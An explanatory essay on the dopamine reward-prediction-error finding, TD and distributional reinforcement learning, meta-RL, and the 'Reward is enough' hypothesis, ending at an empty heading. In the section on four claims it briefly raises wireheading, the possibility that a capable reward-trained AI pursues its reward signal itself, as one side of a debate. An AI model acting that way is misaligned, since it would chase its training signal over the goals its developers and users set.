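# The dopamine prediction-error finding as evidence in arguments about reward-driven AI

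## What dopamine neurons were found to signal, and what it might show about AI

Dopamine is a chemical that a small group of nerve cells in the midbrain releases into large parts of the rest of the brain. Researchers had long connected it with reward. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways that carry it, cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects, and animals on drugs that block its receptors are slower to learn to press a bar for food. Recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys, mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s, then made the connection more precise. The cells fired a short burst when a drop of juice arrived without warning. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the light produced the burst and the juice no longer did. If the juice then failed to arrive, the cells' firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

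A few people who knew both neuroscience and computer science recognised this pattern as the behaviour of the error term in temporal-difference (TD) learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out this method for learning from reward in the 1980s, partly as a model of animal conditioning. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), published in *Science*, compared the recordings with the algorithm and became the standard paper to cite. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected the first primate paper on the idea seven times before it came out in 1996.

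The match interests AI researchers because TD learning belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning behind AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and behind the later stage of ChatGPT's training. When the ACM, the main professional society for computing, gave Barto and Sutton its Turing Award, it cited the dopamine work as an example of AI contributing to neuroscience in return (ACM 2025). In *A Rewarding Line of Work*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sutton calls the parallel "the biggest interaction between engineering and biology" there has been. The interest is understandable, since the brain is the one system everyone agrees has general intelligence, and part of it seemed to run on a known algorithm. The implications for AI are much less clear, and people have drawn contradictory conclusions.

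### Reward, value and the TD error

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward. Reward is a number that scores what has just happened and drives learning. A chess program might get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The counterpart in an animal is an internal signal that things like food and water set off. Laboratory papers often call a drink of juice "the reward", but in the algorithm the reward is the number the juice produces. The reward function is the rule that decides how much reward each event produces. An engineer writes it for a machine, while in animals it is largely innate.

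A learner can acquire a policy, which maps situations to actions, and a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation.

Values help because reward usually comes late. Schultz and his co-authors describe a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze and discovers the mistake many steps later, at a dead end. Working out which choice was to blame is an example of credit assignment, the problem of determining which earlier computations or connections to change because of an outcome. If the rat already has a decent estimate of how good each junction is, the wrong turn shows up immediately as a drop in value.

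That leaves the question of where good estimates come from. Formally, the value V of a state (a situation the learner can be in) is the reward expected now, plus γ times the reward expected one step later, plus γ² times the reward two steps later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant reward count for less. Checking such a prediction directly would mean waiting until all the reward had come in, and remembering in the meantime which estimates were on trial. TD learning avoids the wait by using a consistency condition. If the values are right, then the value of the current state must equal the reward received now plus γ times the value of the next state. When the two sides disagree, the gap between them is the TD error, written δ:

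δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(current state) ← V(current state) + αδ

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. In chess, a move that raises the program's estimate of its chance of winning immediately produces a positive δ, before the game ends. The error δ can also train the policy. If δ is positive after an action, the learner makes that action more likely in that situation, and if δ is negative, less likely.

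The temporal-difference (TD) error builds on a simpler idea, the reward prediction error (RPE), which is reward received minus reward expected. Psychologists had this idea before TD learning existed, from experiments on blocking. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and the light and a sound are then presented together and followed by food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound because the light already predicted the food. The TD error adds one term to the RPE, the value of the next state, which is important in explaining the dopamine findings.

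### A worked example

Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 follows one step later. Let γ = 1, so nothing is discounted, and α = 0.5. All values begin at 0. The light comes on at random times, so the learner cannot predict it. Nearly every moment of waiting is followed by more waiting, so the value of the waiting state stays at about 0.

On trial 1, the light has no value yet, so the error when it comes on is zero: δ = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the update raises the light's value to 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On trial 2, moving from waiting (worth 0) to the light (worth 0.5) produces an error of 0.5 before any juice arrives. The juice is now half expected, so its error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.75. Later trials are calculated the same way.

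| | Value of the light beforehand | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trial 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Trial 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After long training, no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The error has moved from the juice to the light, and it stays there because nothing earlier predicts the light. If a tone regularly came before the light, the error would move to the tone. If the juice is left out after training, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so the absence of an expected reward also produces an error.

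With a longer gap between light and juice, the error moves back toward the light over several trials. If a moment halfway through the gap has its own value, an error of 0.5 appears there on trial 2, and the first error at the light, of 0.25, appears on trial 3. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, describe this as errors tiling backward across the interval until the prediction spans it.

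### The three recordings

The central figure in the 1997 paper has three panels, all from one dopamine neuron in one monkey. Before learning, a drop of fruit juice arrives unpredicted and the neuron fires a burst. After learning, the neuron fires at the light that predicts the juice, and its firing does not change when the juice arrives. In the last panel, the monkey has made a mistake and gets no juice. The neuron fires at the light as usual, but more than a second later its firing falls at the time the juice would have come, although no event occurs then. In the terms of the worked example, the error is 1 at the juice in the first panel, 1 at the light and 0 at the juice in the second, and −1 at the missing juice in the third.

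The middle panel, where the cell bursts at the light but does not respond to the expected juice, is the most important. A cell that signaled plain reward would fire at the juice whether or not the monkey expected it. A cell that signaled only reward received minus reward expected would correctly not respond to the expected juice, but it would have no reason to fire at the light, since no juice arrives then. The extra term in the TD error accounts for the burst at the light. The panel also shows why, on this account, it is wrong to equate dopamine with reward, as people commonly do. Fully expected juice is as much a reward as before, but it produces no phasic dopamine response (the brief burst or dip, as opposed to the slow background level).

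The finding rests on recordings from many neurons, made over years in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory at the University of Fribourg. The researchers used electrodes to record one cell at a time in macaque monkeys, in the substantia nigra, the ventral tegmental area and a neighbouring cell group, where most of the brain's dopamine cells sit. Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993), in *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, trained two male long-tailed macaques to remember which of two levers a light had marked and then reach for it. A correct touch earned a drop of apple juice half a second later. While the animals were learning, 25% of 76 neurons responded to the juice. Once performance was steady, 9% of 163 did. The share responding to the light that opened each trial fell proportionally much less, from 56% to 44%. The 25% is low, probably because these monkeys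 had already learned a simpler version of the task, so the juice was seldom a complete surprise.

Schultz (1998), in *Predictive Reward Signal of Dopamine Neurons*, reports that his laboratory tested roughly 100 to 250 dopamine neurons in each situation. About 75% responded when a monkey's hand touched a hidden morsel of food, and 55 to 70% responded to lights and sounds that predicted reward. Most of the others did not respond. The neuron in the figure is therefore typical of the majority, whose responses were fairly uniform.

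Schultz reports that juice given outside any task kept producing bursts through several months of experiments, which is evidence that the cells had not simply become used to juice. *Importance of unpredictability for reward responses in primate dopamine neurons* (Schultz and Mirenowicz, 1994) had compared responses to predicted and unpredicted juice in a separate study, also with two macaques. When the experimenters delayed the juice by half a second or a second, the neurons' firing dipped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived. The laboratory's next study, *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998), followed the responses through single learning episodes and found that they changed as the monkey's predictions did. A later review, *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, lists two dozen monkey papers that found prediction-error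 responses, at least six of them with Schultz as an author. The evidence for the basic pattern is about as strong as any in single-cell physiology.

The recordings match TD learning only in the sign and timing of the errors, with firing that rises, stays the same or falls when the TD error is positive, zero or negative. The three panels do not test whether the errors have the sizes that the equation gives, and a dip could hardly be as large as a burst, because these cells fire slowly at rest and their rate cannot fall below zero. Schultz and colleagues also ran a simulation, in which the modelled error moved from the reward to the earliest cue and went sharply negative on the one trial without reward. For this, they had to assume that the brain keeps a separate adjustable weight for every moment after the light comes on. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain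 represents elapsed time, so this part of the model was a convenience.

The simple model also gets one case wrong. When the juice comes early, it predicts a dip in firing at the usual time, because no juice arrives then. Schultz's neurons fired at the early juice but showed no dip later. In a fix that Starkweather and Uchida describe, the animal infers from the early juice that the trial is over, and the error is computed from that inference.

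The recordings came before the interpretation. In 1993, Schultz and colleagues thought the cells were involved in attention and motivation, and their summary did not mention a temporal-difference (TD) error. By 1997 the data had not changed, but they had been paired with an algorithm that explained with a single equation why a cell should respond first to juice, then to a light that predicts juice, and then to the absence of expected juice.

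### Learning without a model, with a model, and without reward

The learner in the worked example stores one number for the light and adjusts it, with no representation of why juice follows light. Choosing by stored values or habits like this is called model-free RL, while planning with a learned model of the world is called model-based RL. If a corridor in the rat's maze is blocked, a rat with a map of the maze can work out a detour immediately. A rat with only stored values has to run into the barrier and then update those values one junction at a time, working back from the barrier.

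The distinction between model-based and model-free agents is less sharp than it sounds, and both can use TD errors. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, describes an agent that learns the value of each state by TD, then chooses an action by using a model to look one step ahead. He contrasts it with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action directly and needs no model when choosing. Finding a TD error in the brain therefore does not show which kind of agent the brain is.

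Self-supervised learning uses no reward. The learner predicts one part of its data from another part, and the data show whether the prediction was right. Language models learn this way when they predict the next word of a text, as do systems that predict the next frame of a video. The error is detailed, since it shows what the prediction should have been. A TD error, by contrast, is a single number sent to every part of the learner. ChatGPT's training used both kinds of learning, first text prediction and then RL from human feedback. Brains may well use both too, and recordings from dopamine cells don't show how much they use each.

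### Four claims

Writers on AI have used the dopamine finding to support four claims, and their arguments often begin with one and end with another.

The signal claim, that dopamine carries something like a temporal-difference (TD) error, is the closest to the recordings but still goes beyond them. Schultz and his co-authors note that a brain learning by TD needs a measure of reward, a signal for the change in predicted reward, a place where the two are added, and a way to deliver the sum to the connections that make the predictions and change them. Recordings of firing bear on the first three, but they don't show whether the bursts teach anything or merely accompany learning. Testing that requires experiments that switch the cells on and off. Starkweather and Uchida review a number of these in rodents and find that they largely support a teaching role, while others hold that dopamine also,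 or mainly, signals things like salience or movement.

The component claim is that TD-like learning is a sound part of an AI design because the brain uses it. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued more generally in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that finding a known algorithm in the brain is "strong support for its plausibility" as a part of a general intelligence. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, reported signs that dopamine cells in mice follow a newer variant of TD, and said that this gave them "increased confidence that AI research is on the right track".

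Even if the signal claim is true in every detail, the component claim needs two more premises. The first is that what evolution settled on for a brain made of slow cells on a small energy budget is a good guide to what works in a computer. The second is that the TD-like part of the brain matters for intelligence, and not only for tasks like learning where to find juice. The 1997 paper gives some reason for caution, since it suggests that a single broadcast number might be enough for learning only when the range of choices is limited. It points out that an animal that cannot tell which stimulus caused the error may learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

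The sufficiency claim, that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence, is much bolder. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton (2021), hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They also conjecture that an agent that learned well enough by trial and error to maximise reward, in a rich enough environment, would come to show general intelligence. Even if the component claim is sound, reward learning may be only one of many components. Getting from that claim to sufficiency requires the further premise that nothing else is needed as a separate objective, neither prediction for its own sake nor built-in knowledge. Evidence about dopamine cells cannot establish that premise. Silver and his co-authors also set aside how the agent works inside, so their hypothesis could still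 hold if no brain had ever computed a TD error.

The values claim is any claim that reward-driven learning in brains shows what goals a reward-trained AI will acquire. People cite the dopamine finding for opposite conclusions about those goals. Some point to wireheading, which is acting on the reward signal itself instead of on the things it was meant to reward. Rats with electrodes in certain brain areas often prefer pressing a bar that stimulates those areas to food and sex, so perhaps a sufficiently capable AI trained by reward will also pursue its reward signal. Others point out that most people, who presumably learned by something like the same mechanism, care about their children, friends and food, and would turn down the electrode.

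Even the sufficiency claim would not decide between them, because it concerns abilities, not goals. Silver and his co-authors themselves suggest that many different reward signals could lead to much the same intelligence. The TD equation does not help either, because it describes how an error changes a stored value and has no term for what the learner wants. A system can become very good at getting reward without ever being reward-seeking, which means pursuing reward or a grader's approval as a goal. So the values claim needs one premise about what kind of motive this sort of learning leaves behind, and another that an AI's training resembles an animal's life closely enough for the same motive to form. The two differ in at least one way, since a chatbot is trained on a large part of the internet before it receives its first reward.

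## The case that the brain's use of an algorithm supports it for AI

Hassabis and three colleagues make the component claim most fully in a 2017 review. All four held posts both at DeepMind and in a university department of neuroscience or psychology. They argue that there are a vast number of ways to build a learning machine and that probably very few of them lead to general intelligence, so researchers need a way to decide where to look. Since the human brain already has general intelligence, studying how it works should narrow the search.

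They expect the brain to help in two ways, which they call inspiration and validation. In inspiration, engineers borrow an idea from neuroscience. For example, DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels and the score alone, stores some of its past experience and learns from it again later. That idea came from theories of how the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, works with the rest of the cortex. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a shorter version of the argument for general readers, describes how cells in a resting rat repeat the activity patterns they produced while it ran through a maze.

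In validation, neuroscientists find that the brain uses an algorithm that AI researchers had already developed. For Hassabis and colleagues, such a discovery is a reason to think that the algorithm belongs in a general intelligence, and it should influence where research effort goes. For example, if an algorithm turned out to be central to how the brain works, they would expect further engineering work on it to pay off, even if it performed somewhat worse than its designers hoped and they might otherwise have dropped it.

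Hassabis and colleagues say that what works is ultimately all that matters in engineering, and that biological plausibility is "a guide, not a strict requirement". The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system like the brain: the goal of its computation, the procedure that reaches the goal, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Hassabis and colleagues want to borrow the goal and the procedure and mostly leave the machinery aside. The dopamine finding suits this approach well because it matches a pattern of firing to an equation, and the equation is the same whether cells or transistors compute it.

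The review also describes the brain as a set of interacting subsystems for things like memory, language and control, with no single principle governing all its learning. TD learning would be one component among several, so the review does not make the sufficiency claim.

TD learning is the review's main example of ideas passing in both directions between neuroscience and AI, which Hassabis and colleagues call a "virtuous circle". Psychologists had found that a stimulus can become attractive to an animal without ever being paired with food, if it comes before another stimulus that already predicts food. TD learning, Sutton and Barto's method, explains this because anything with a learned value produces a positive error when it arrives. Engineers then used TD methods in programs that played backgammon and Go at expert level, and in the 1990s neuroscientists used them to explain the dopamine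 recordings.

TD learning is not an ideal example of validation, though, because the algorithm came partly from the study of animals, so it is less surprising that animals' brains seem to use it. A cleaner case would be an algorithm that engineers developed to make machines perform better and neuroscientists only later found in the brain. DeepMind researchers reported such a case in January 2020.

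### Learning a spread of rewards instead of an average

The TD learner described earlier stores one number for each situation. When the outcome is a matter of chance, that number settles at the average, which is sometimes a poor description of what will happen. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson give the example of a computer-controlled figure jumping over a gap. The figure will either land safely or fall, and the average of those two outcomes describes neither.

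Distributional RL, which AI researchers developed into a high-performing method from 2017 onwards, learns the whole range of possible rewards and how likely each one is. The simplest version, distributional TD, needs only a small change to the ordinary algorithm. Instead of one value, the learner keeps many, V₁, V₂ and so on, and each of these predictors has two learning rates. It uses α⁺ when the reward is better than it predicted and α⁻ when the reward is worse. If the reward r comes immediately, the error for predictor i is

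δᵢ = r − Vᵢ

and the update is

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δᵢ if δᵢ is positive, and Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δᵢ otherwise.

Each predictor stops moving, on average, when its upward and downward corrections balance. If one smell always comes before 4 drops of water, and another comes before 2 drops half the time and 6 drops the other half, an ordinary TD learner gives both smells a value of 4. A predictor that weights positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones settles at 5 for the second smell, where the 6-drop trials push it up by 3 × 1 and the 2-drop trials pull it down by 1 × 3. A predictor with the opposite weighting settles at 3.

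| Weight on positive errors : weight on negative errors | Value if the reward is always 4 | Value if the reward is 2 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 : 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 : 1 | 4 | 5 |

A group of predictors with different weightings can therefore tell the two smells apart, even though the average reward is the same. With enough predictors, their values together describe the full shape of the reward distribution. Researchers call predictors that settle above the average optimistic and those that settle below it pessimistic. A predictor's asymmetry is the balance between its two rates, α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻), which is 0.75 for the optimistic predictor in the table and 0.5 for an ordinary TD learner. When reward comes later, the learner adds the discounted value of the next situation to r, as in ordinary TD, but it picks this value at random from the next situation's predictors.

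Distributional learning works very well in machines, and could at least double an agent's performance on a standard set of 57 Atari games. This is odd because the agents still chose their actions by the average of the predicted distribution and ignored the rest of the information in it. They probably improved because having to predict the distribution makes a neural network learn more about its surroundings.

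*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) tested this explanation in a small simulation. A network saw a picture of either a dog or a bird. A bird always led to a reward of 1. A dog led to −1 or 3 with equal chance, so its average was also 1. The distributional network learned to tell dogs from birds, but the ordinary TD network did not, since nothing in its task required it. When the researchers changed the rule so that a dog always led to 3, the distributional network corrected its prediction much faster. Most of that advantage disappeared when they also replaced the animals with aeroplanes and ships, so that what the network had learned about dogs and birds no longer helped.

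### Forty dopamine cells

The same paper tested whether dopamine cells work this way, using existing recordings from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. The laboratory had recorded from the ventral tegmental area of mice whose dopamine cells responded to blue light, which let the experimenters confirm which cells they were recording. In the main task, a mouse received a drop of water of one of seven sizes, chosen at random: 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microlitres. On half of the trials, a smell came 1.5 seconds before the water but did not indicate the size of the drop. Six mice learned the task, and the analysis used 40 cells from five of them.

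On the standard theory, all the cells should carry the same error, so a reward smaller than the average should make every cell dip and a larger one should make every cell burst. Dabney and colleagues looked for each cell's reversal point, the drop size at which its response changed from a dip to a burst. Some cells reversed between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest. After a 5-microlitre drop, 13 of the 40 cells fired significantly above baseline and 10 significantly below. When the researchers split the trials randomly in half and estimated each cell's reversal point from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.58, which would be very unlikely if the differences between cells were only noise. The same variety appeared within the mouse with the most cells, where 6 of 16 fired above baseline for the 5-microlitre drop and 5 fired below, which differences in expectation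 between mice would not explain.

More specifically, distributional TD predicts that a cell that responds more steeply to rewards above its reversal point than to rewards below it should have a high reversal point, because it belongs to an optimistic predictor. Dabney and colleagues measured the two slopes for each cell and calculated its asymmetry. The average was 0.48, close to the even balance of ordinary TD, but many individual cells were well above or below it. The researchers measured asymmetry and reversal point on separate halves of the trials to avoid creating a correlation by accident, and the two were still strongly correlated (P = 0.00008).

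The researchers also tried to infer from the cells alone what rewards the mice had been getting. According to the theory, each cell's reversal point and asymmetry together determine one feature of the reward distribution. A computer searched for the distribution that best fitted all the cells, and the result had several peaks and closely resembled the real distribution. The procedure failed on simulated cells that followed ordinary TD, and it did badly when the researchers distorted the real cells' asymmetries. But they assumed the theory in making the reconstruction, so a good match shows that the measurements fit together as the theory requires, not that any other part of the mouse's brain uses the information.

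A second task, with five other mice and 31 cells, used smells that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Some cells responded to the 50% smell almost as they did to the 90% one, and others almost as they did to the 10% one. Dabney and colleagues counted 10 significantly optimistic cells and 9 significantly pessimistic ones, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Most of the cells came from separate sessions, so a mouse's mood on the day might have produced the differences. But how eagerly a mouse licked in anticipation of water did not predict how optimistic its cells were, and four cells recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed.

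Dabney and Kurth-Nelson took the result as validation in the sense of the 2017 review. It increased their confidence in the direction of AI research because the brain, the most intelligent entity they knew of, was already using the algorithm. But the result came from mice, and people who call the brain the most intelligent thing known usually mean the human brain. Whether the inference would be sound even for a human brain is a separate question. The order of events fits the argument better than it did for TD, though. DeepMind's researchers adopted distributional learning because it raised game scores, and only then looked for it in dopamine cells.

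### Other explanations for the variety

The first analysis of the same recordings, by Eshel and colleagues (2016), reached almost the opposite conclusion, that dopamine cells share one response curve, which is larger in some cells than in others. In the supplement to their paper, Dabney and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the time window each group analysed. Eshel's group averaged the firing over the first 600 milliseconds after the reward. Dabney's group left out the first 200, because the cells respond to the click of the water feeder whatever the size of the drop. A shared curve explains 80% of the variation between responses in the longer window and 40% in the shorter one. Leaving out the early response is reasonable, but it makes the cells look much more varied, and Eshel's group did not misread the data when it found them nearly uniform.

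Dabney and colleagues also simulated several ways in which ordinary TD cells might look distributional. Random noise in each cell's firing would not produce reversal points that stay the same from one half of the trials to the other. In another model, every cell had the same prediction, with a constant bias and an upper limit on its firing. To the researchers' surprise, this produced reversal points that looked reliably different though they were identical. A model with a shared prediction but a different slope for each cell did the same.

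The variety in reversal points alone is weak evidence. The case rests mostly on its correlation with asymmetry, which neither model reproduced. In the model with the constant bias, the correlation had the wrong sign. Fitting straight lines to curved responses can create such a correlation artificially, but when Dabney and colleagues fitted curves instead, it fell to 0.41 and remained significant.

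The theory also requires an optimistic dopamine cell to train an optimistic predictor, which must send its predictions back to roughly the same cell. If the signals mix completely, the system becomes ordinary TD. In the simulations, quite a lot of mixing did no harm as long as neighbouring cells stayed loosely connected.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, a review by Lowet, Zheng and colleagues from later in 2020, points out that learning the distribution of rewards helps machines by training the inner layers of deep networks. It doesn't help a single-layer network predict the average reward. The brain may therefore use the algorithm without benefiting as an Atari agent does, and in 2020 nobody had tested this.

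### Later tests

*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later reported the same pattern outside the dopamine cells, in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in decisions. The cells differed in the values they predicted, and these differences again went with asymmetries in how they responded to positive and negative errors. The cells also differed consistently in how fast they learned from better and from worse outcomes. This last result bears more directly on the theory, which is about learning. The 2020 recordings could not show it because the mice were already well trained.

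Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test so far, reported in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, also published in *Nature*. They recorded from the striatum, the main target of the dopamine cells and, according to the theory, where the brain stores its predictions. They used the example in the table above, with amounts in microlitres of water. Two smells meant no water, two meant 4 microlitres every time, and two meant either 2 or 6 with equal chance. Mice licked equally in anticipation of the fixed and variable rewards, so a difference in brain activity between the two would be hard to attribute to the mice preferring one or moving differently.

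In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Lowet and colleagues report recordings from 13,997 cells in 12 mice. Activity across the population differed more between a smell that predicted a fixed reward and one that predicted a variable reward than between two smells that predicted the same thing. A classifier trained to separate one fixed smell from one variable smell could also separate the other pair. The striatum therefore seems to represent how uncertain a reward is, separately from the smell that predicts it. The effect was modest. It appeared in the second-largest dimension of the activity, which accounted for about 10% of the variation between types of trial. The largest dimension, which followed the average reward, accounted for 73%. Individual cells that tracked the variance were rarer than the researchers expected from the cells' responses to the smells alone.

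Lowet and colleagues then killed dopamine cells supplying one side of the brain in five mice before training them. On that side, the striatum separated fixed from variable rewards less well, which is good evidence that dopamine helps build the distributional code. It also distinguished the smells less clearly, as one would expect if distributional learning improves what the brain learns about its surroundings. But it still encoded average reward. Lowet and colleagues suggest that some dopamine cells may have survived, or that the healthy side of the brain may have supplied the information. They also allow that the brain may be able to learn average values without dopamine, which would count against the original theory.

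The study also proposes a mechanism. Most cells in the striatum carry one of two kinds of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2. Bursts of dopamine mainly strengthen connections onto D1 cells, and dips mainly strengthen those onto D2 cells. D1 cells should therefore learn more from better-than-expected rewards and come to represent the upper end of the reward distribution, while D2 cells should come to represent the lower end. Imaging of about 2,000 cells in eight mice matched this prediction. When the experimenters switched either type on or off with light, the mice's licking also changed as the model predicted for each smell. A close variant of the model fitted about as well, so the exact learning rule is still uncertain.

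Lowet and colleagues call their results the first direct evidence for distributional RL in the mammalian brain, which implies they consider the 2020 result indirect. They also mention rival accounts of the dopamine data, according to some of which the brain may not encode a probability distribution over rewards. One of their co-authors has since reported that only some dopamine cells carry a pure prediction error. *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025), a conference abstract, reports the distributional pattern in those cells, which send their signals widely through the striatum. It also reports other dopamine signals that differ from region to region. The evidence for some kind of distributional code in mice is now fairly good, but nearly all of it comes from Uchida's laboratory, and it would be more convincing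 if another group had repeated the dopamine result.

### A slow learner that trains a fast one

DeepMind's researchers have drawn another idea from AI about what dopamine does. A TD learner makes small corrections over many trials, but people and monkeys can often learn a new rule in one or two. The psychologist Harry Harlow showed this in 1949 by having monkeys look for food under one of two unfamiliar objects. After a few trials he replaced both objects with new ones, and he repeated this for hundreds of pairs. Eventually the monkeys had learned how to learn this kind of problem and needed only one trial with a new pair. If the first object they tried had no food under it, they switched to the other and stayed with it.

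A neural network can acquire the same ability through meta-reinforcement learning. The network must be recurrent, meaning that its activity feeds back into itself, so that it can hold on to information about recent events. An ordinary RL algorithm slowly adjusts the network's connections over many related tasks. Tracking which recent choices were rewarded, and acting on that information, helps in all of these tasks, so the algorithm shapes a network that does this. The trained network can then adapt to a new task through changes in its activity, with its connections fixed. Hassabis and colleagues describe the result as a second RL algorithm that emerges inside the network and learns faster than the one that produced it.

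They suggested that the brain might be organised this way, with dopamine as the slow trainer and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, as the recurrent network. Wang and colleagues (2018), also mostly at DeepMind, developed this into a full theory in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They trained a recurrent network on a version of Harlow's task, with pictures in place of objects, and then froze its connections. Given two new pictures, the network guessed on the first trial and usually chose correctly from the second one on, much like the monkeys. In another simulation, the network learned to take account of a task's structure, although its training algorithm was model-free. The prediction errors then reflected that structure too, as brain scans of people doing a similar task had suggested. Botvinick and colleagues (2020), in a review of deep RL written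 for neuroscientists, present the theory as one of the hypotheses that neuroscientists can draw from AI research.

Unlike the mouse recordings, this evidence comes from simulations, which show that slow reward learning can produce a fast learner and that such a system reproduces several earlier findings. But they don't establish that the prefrontal cortex acquires its abilities this way, and a network that had learned mainly by predicting its inputs might be able to do the same things.

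If the theory is right, the dopamine finding would validate TD learning as one part of the design, but much of the quick, flexible learning that people associate with intelligence would happen in the network that TD learning had trained. The theory also weakens an obvious objection to the component claim, that an algorithm which needs many trials to learn about a drop of juice is too slow to matter much for intelligence. On this account, the network's quick learning depends largely on training with varied tasks, because training on a single problem would not require it to learn how to learn.

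## The claim that maximising reward is enough for general intelligence

Hassabis and colleagues treated TD learning as only one part of the brain's design. Four years later, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, also at DeepMind, suggested in *Reward is enough* (2021) that the single goal of maximising reward could account for all of intelligence. Their paper is the main source of the sufficiency claim.

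AI researchers had usually given each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception, or parsing sentences or predicting the next word for language. This worked well for building specialised systems, but the abilities were very hard to combine. Silver and colleagues propose, as a thought experiment, that an agent pursuing reward might need all of these abilities anyway, and so end up with them already working together.

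### The squirrel, the kitchen robot and the game of Go

"Reward is enough", by Silver and colleagues, hypothesises that intelligence serves the maximisation of reward. This is meant to explain abilities that an animal or machine already has. The paper also conjectures that a powerful enough reinforcement learning agent could acquire most or all of those abilities, which is a claim about how to produce them.

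The first example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose reward is satiation. To keep hunger down, it has to recognise good nuts, collect them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to mislead other squirrels about the locations, which takes some social intelligence. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, perhaps as scored by a person who looks in occasionally, would need a similar range of abilities. It must tell clean plates from dirty ones and handle both. It would also do better if it could follow conversations well enough to predict messes, or persuade small children to make less mess.

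Silver and colleagues think that explaining an ability by the goal it serves goes deeper than the usual explanation. A researcher who trains a system to tell crocodiles from logs has described an ability without explaining why anything would have it. The goal of staying alive explains it, because an animal that mistakes a crocodile for a log may be eaten.

The examples support the hypothesis much better than they support the conjecture. Suppose a squirrel inherits most of its skill at burying nuts. The hypothesis still holds because the skill serves the squirrel's hunger, but the squirrel did not learn the skill from reward. Silver and his co-authors also appeal to evolution, and Sutton often points out that selection for reproduction, a very simple goal, produced all the complexity of living things. But evolution worked on populations over an enormous number of lifetimes, while the conjecture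 is about what one agent can learn from its own experience.

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from board games. In a lecture on the paper, Precup explains that earlier Go programmers worked separately on recognising good shapes of stones, searching for local tactics and the mathematics of endgames. AlphaGo's one goal was to win as often as possible, and it became better at all three than earlier programs. It also learned to balance territory against influence and attack against defence. Its successor, AlphaZero, started without any human games. Sutton, who plays chess, has said he was very impressed that AlphaZero would give up pieces for a long-term advantage.

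These programs show that one simple reward can produce many skills within a game. But games are unusually easy to learn in, because programmers can supply the rules. Sutton made this point himself in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He said that AlphaGo could plan because "we know how the moves work", whereas AI has hardly any examples of a system that learns how its world works and then uses that knowledge to plan. Precup also concedes in her lecture that most of the environments RL researchers use are "definitely NOT rich enough" for the conjecture, although the natural world is.

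### Why prediction, imitation and stored data are not supposed to suffice

In her lecture, Precup considers several things besides reward that might also be enough for general intelligence. One is supervised learning, in which the learner imitates a teacher's examples of the right answer. Precup says the problem is that these examples suit the teacher's surroundings and goal, which may not be the learner's.

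Unsupervised learning, which includes the self-supervised prediction described earlier, provides no goal for choosing actions. According to the lecture, the world may also be too complex to model in full, in which case a learner needs goals to know which parts deserve attention. Finally, learning offline from a large dataset collected in advance is limited because the real world is much larger and richer than any dataset, and an agent that can act in it will keep encountering things the data left out.

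The argument about prediction is correct that a system that only predicts has no reason to do one thing instead of another. But a system might still do nearly all of its learning by prediction and need only a little reward to point it in a useful direction. The argument that goals determine what a learner attends to is better because it concerns the learning itself, but how much attention a good predictor wastes on irrelevant detail is an empirical question.

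Language was the hardest case for Silver and his co-authors even in 2021. "Reward is enough" acknowledges that the major recent advances in language came from predicting the next word, but suggests that this might not produce purposeful conversation, or language combined with other actions. Chatbots have since become good at both. This doesn't refute the paper, because developers also train chatbots with reward, and which kind of training deserves the credit is debatable. But prediction took language much further than most people in RL expected. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the success of large language models was "totally unanticipated" and an amazing scientific breakthrough.

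### Where dopamine comes in

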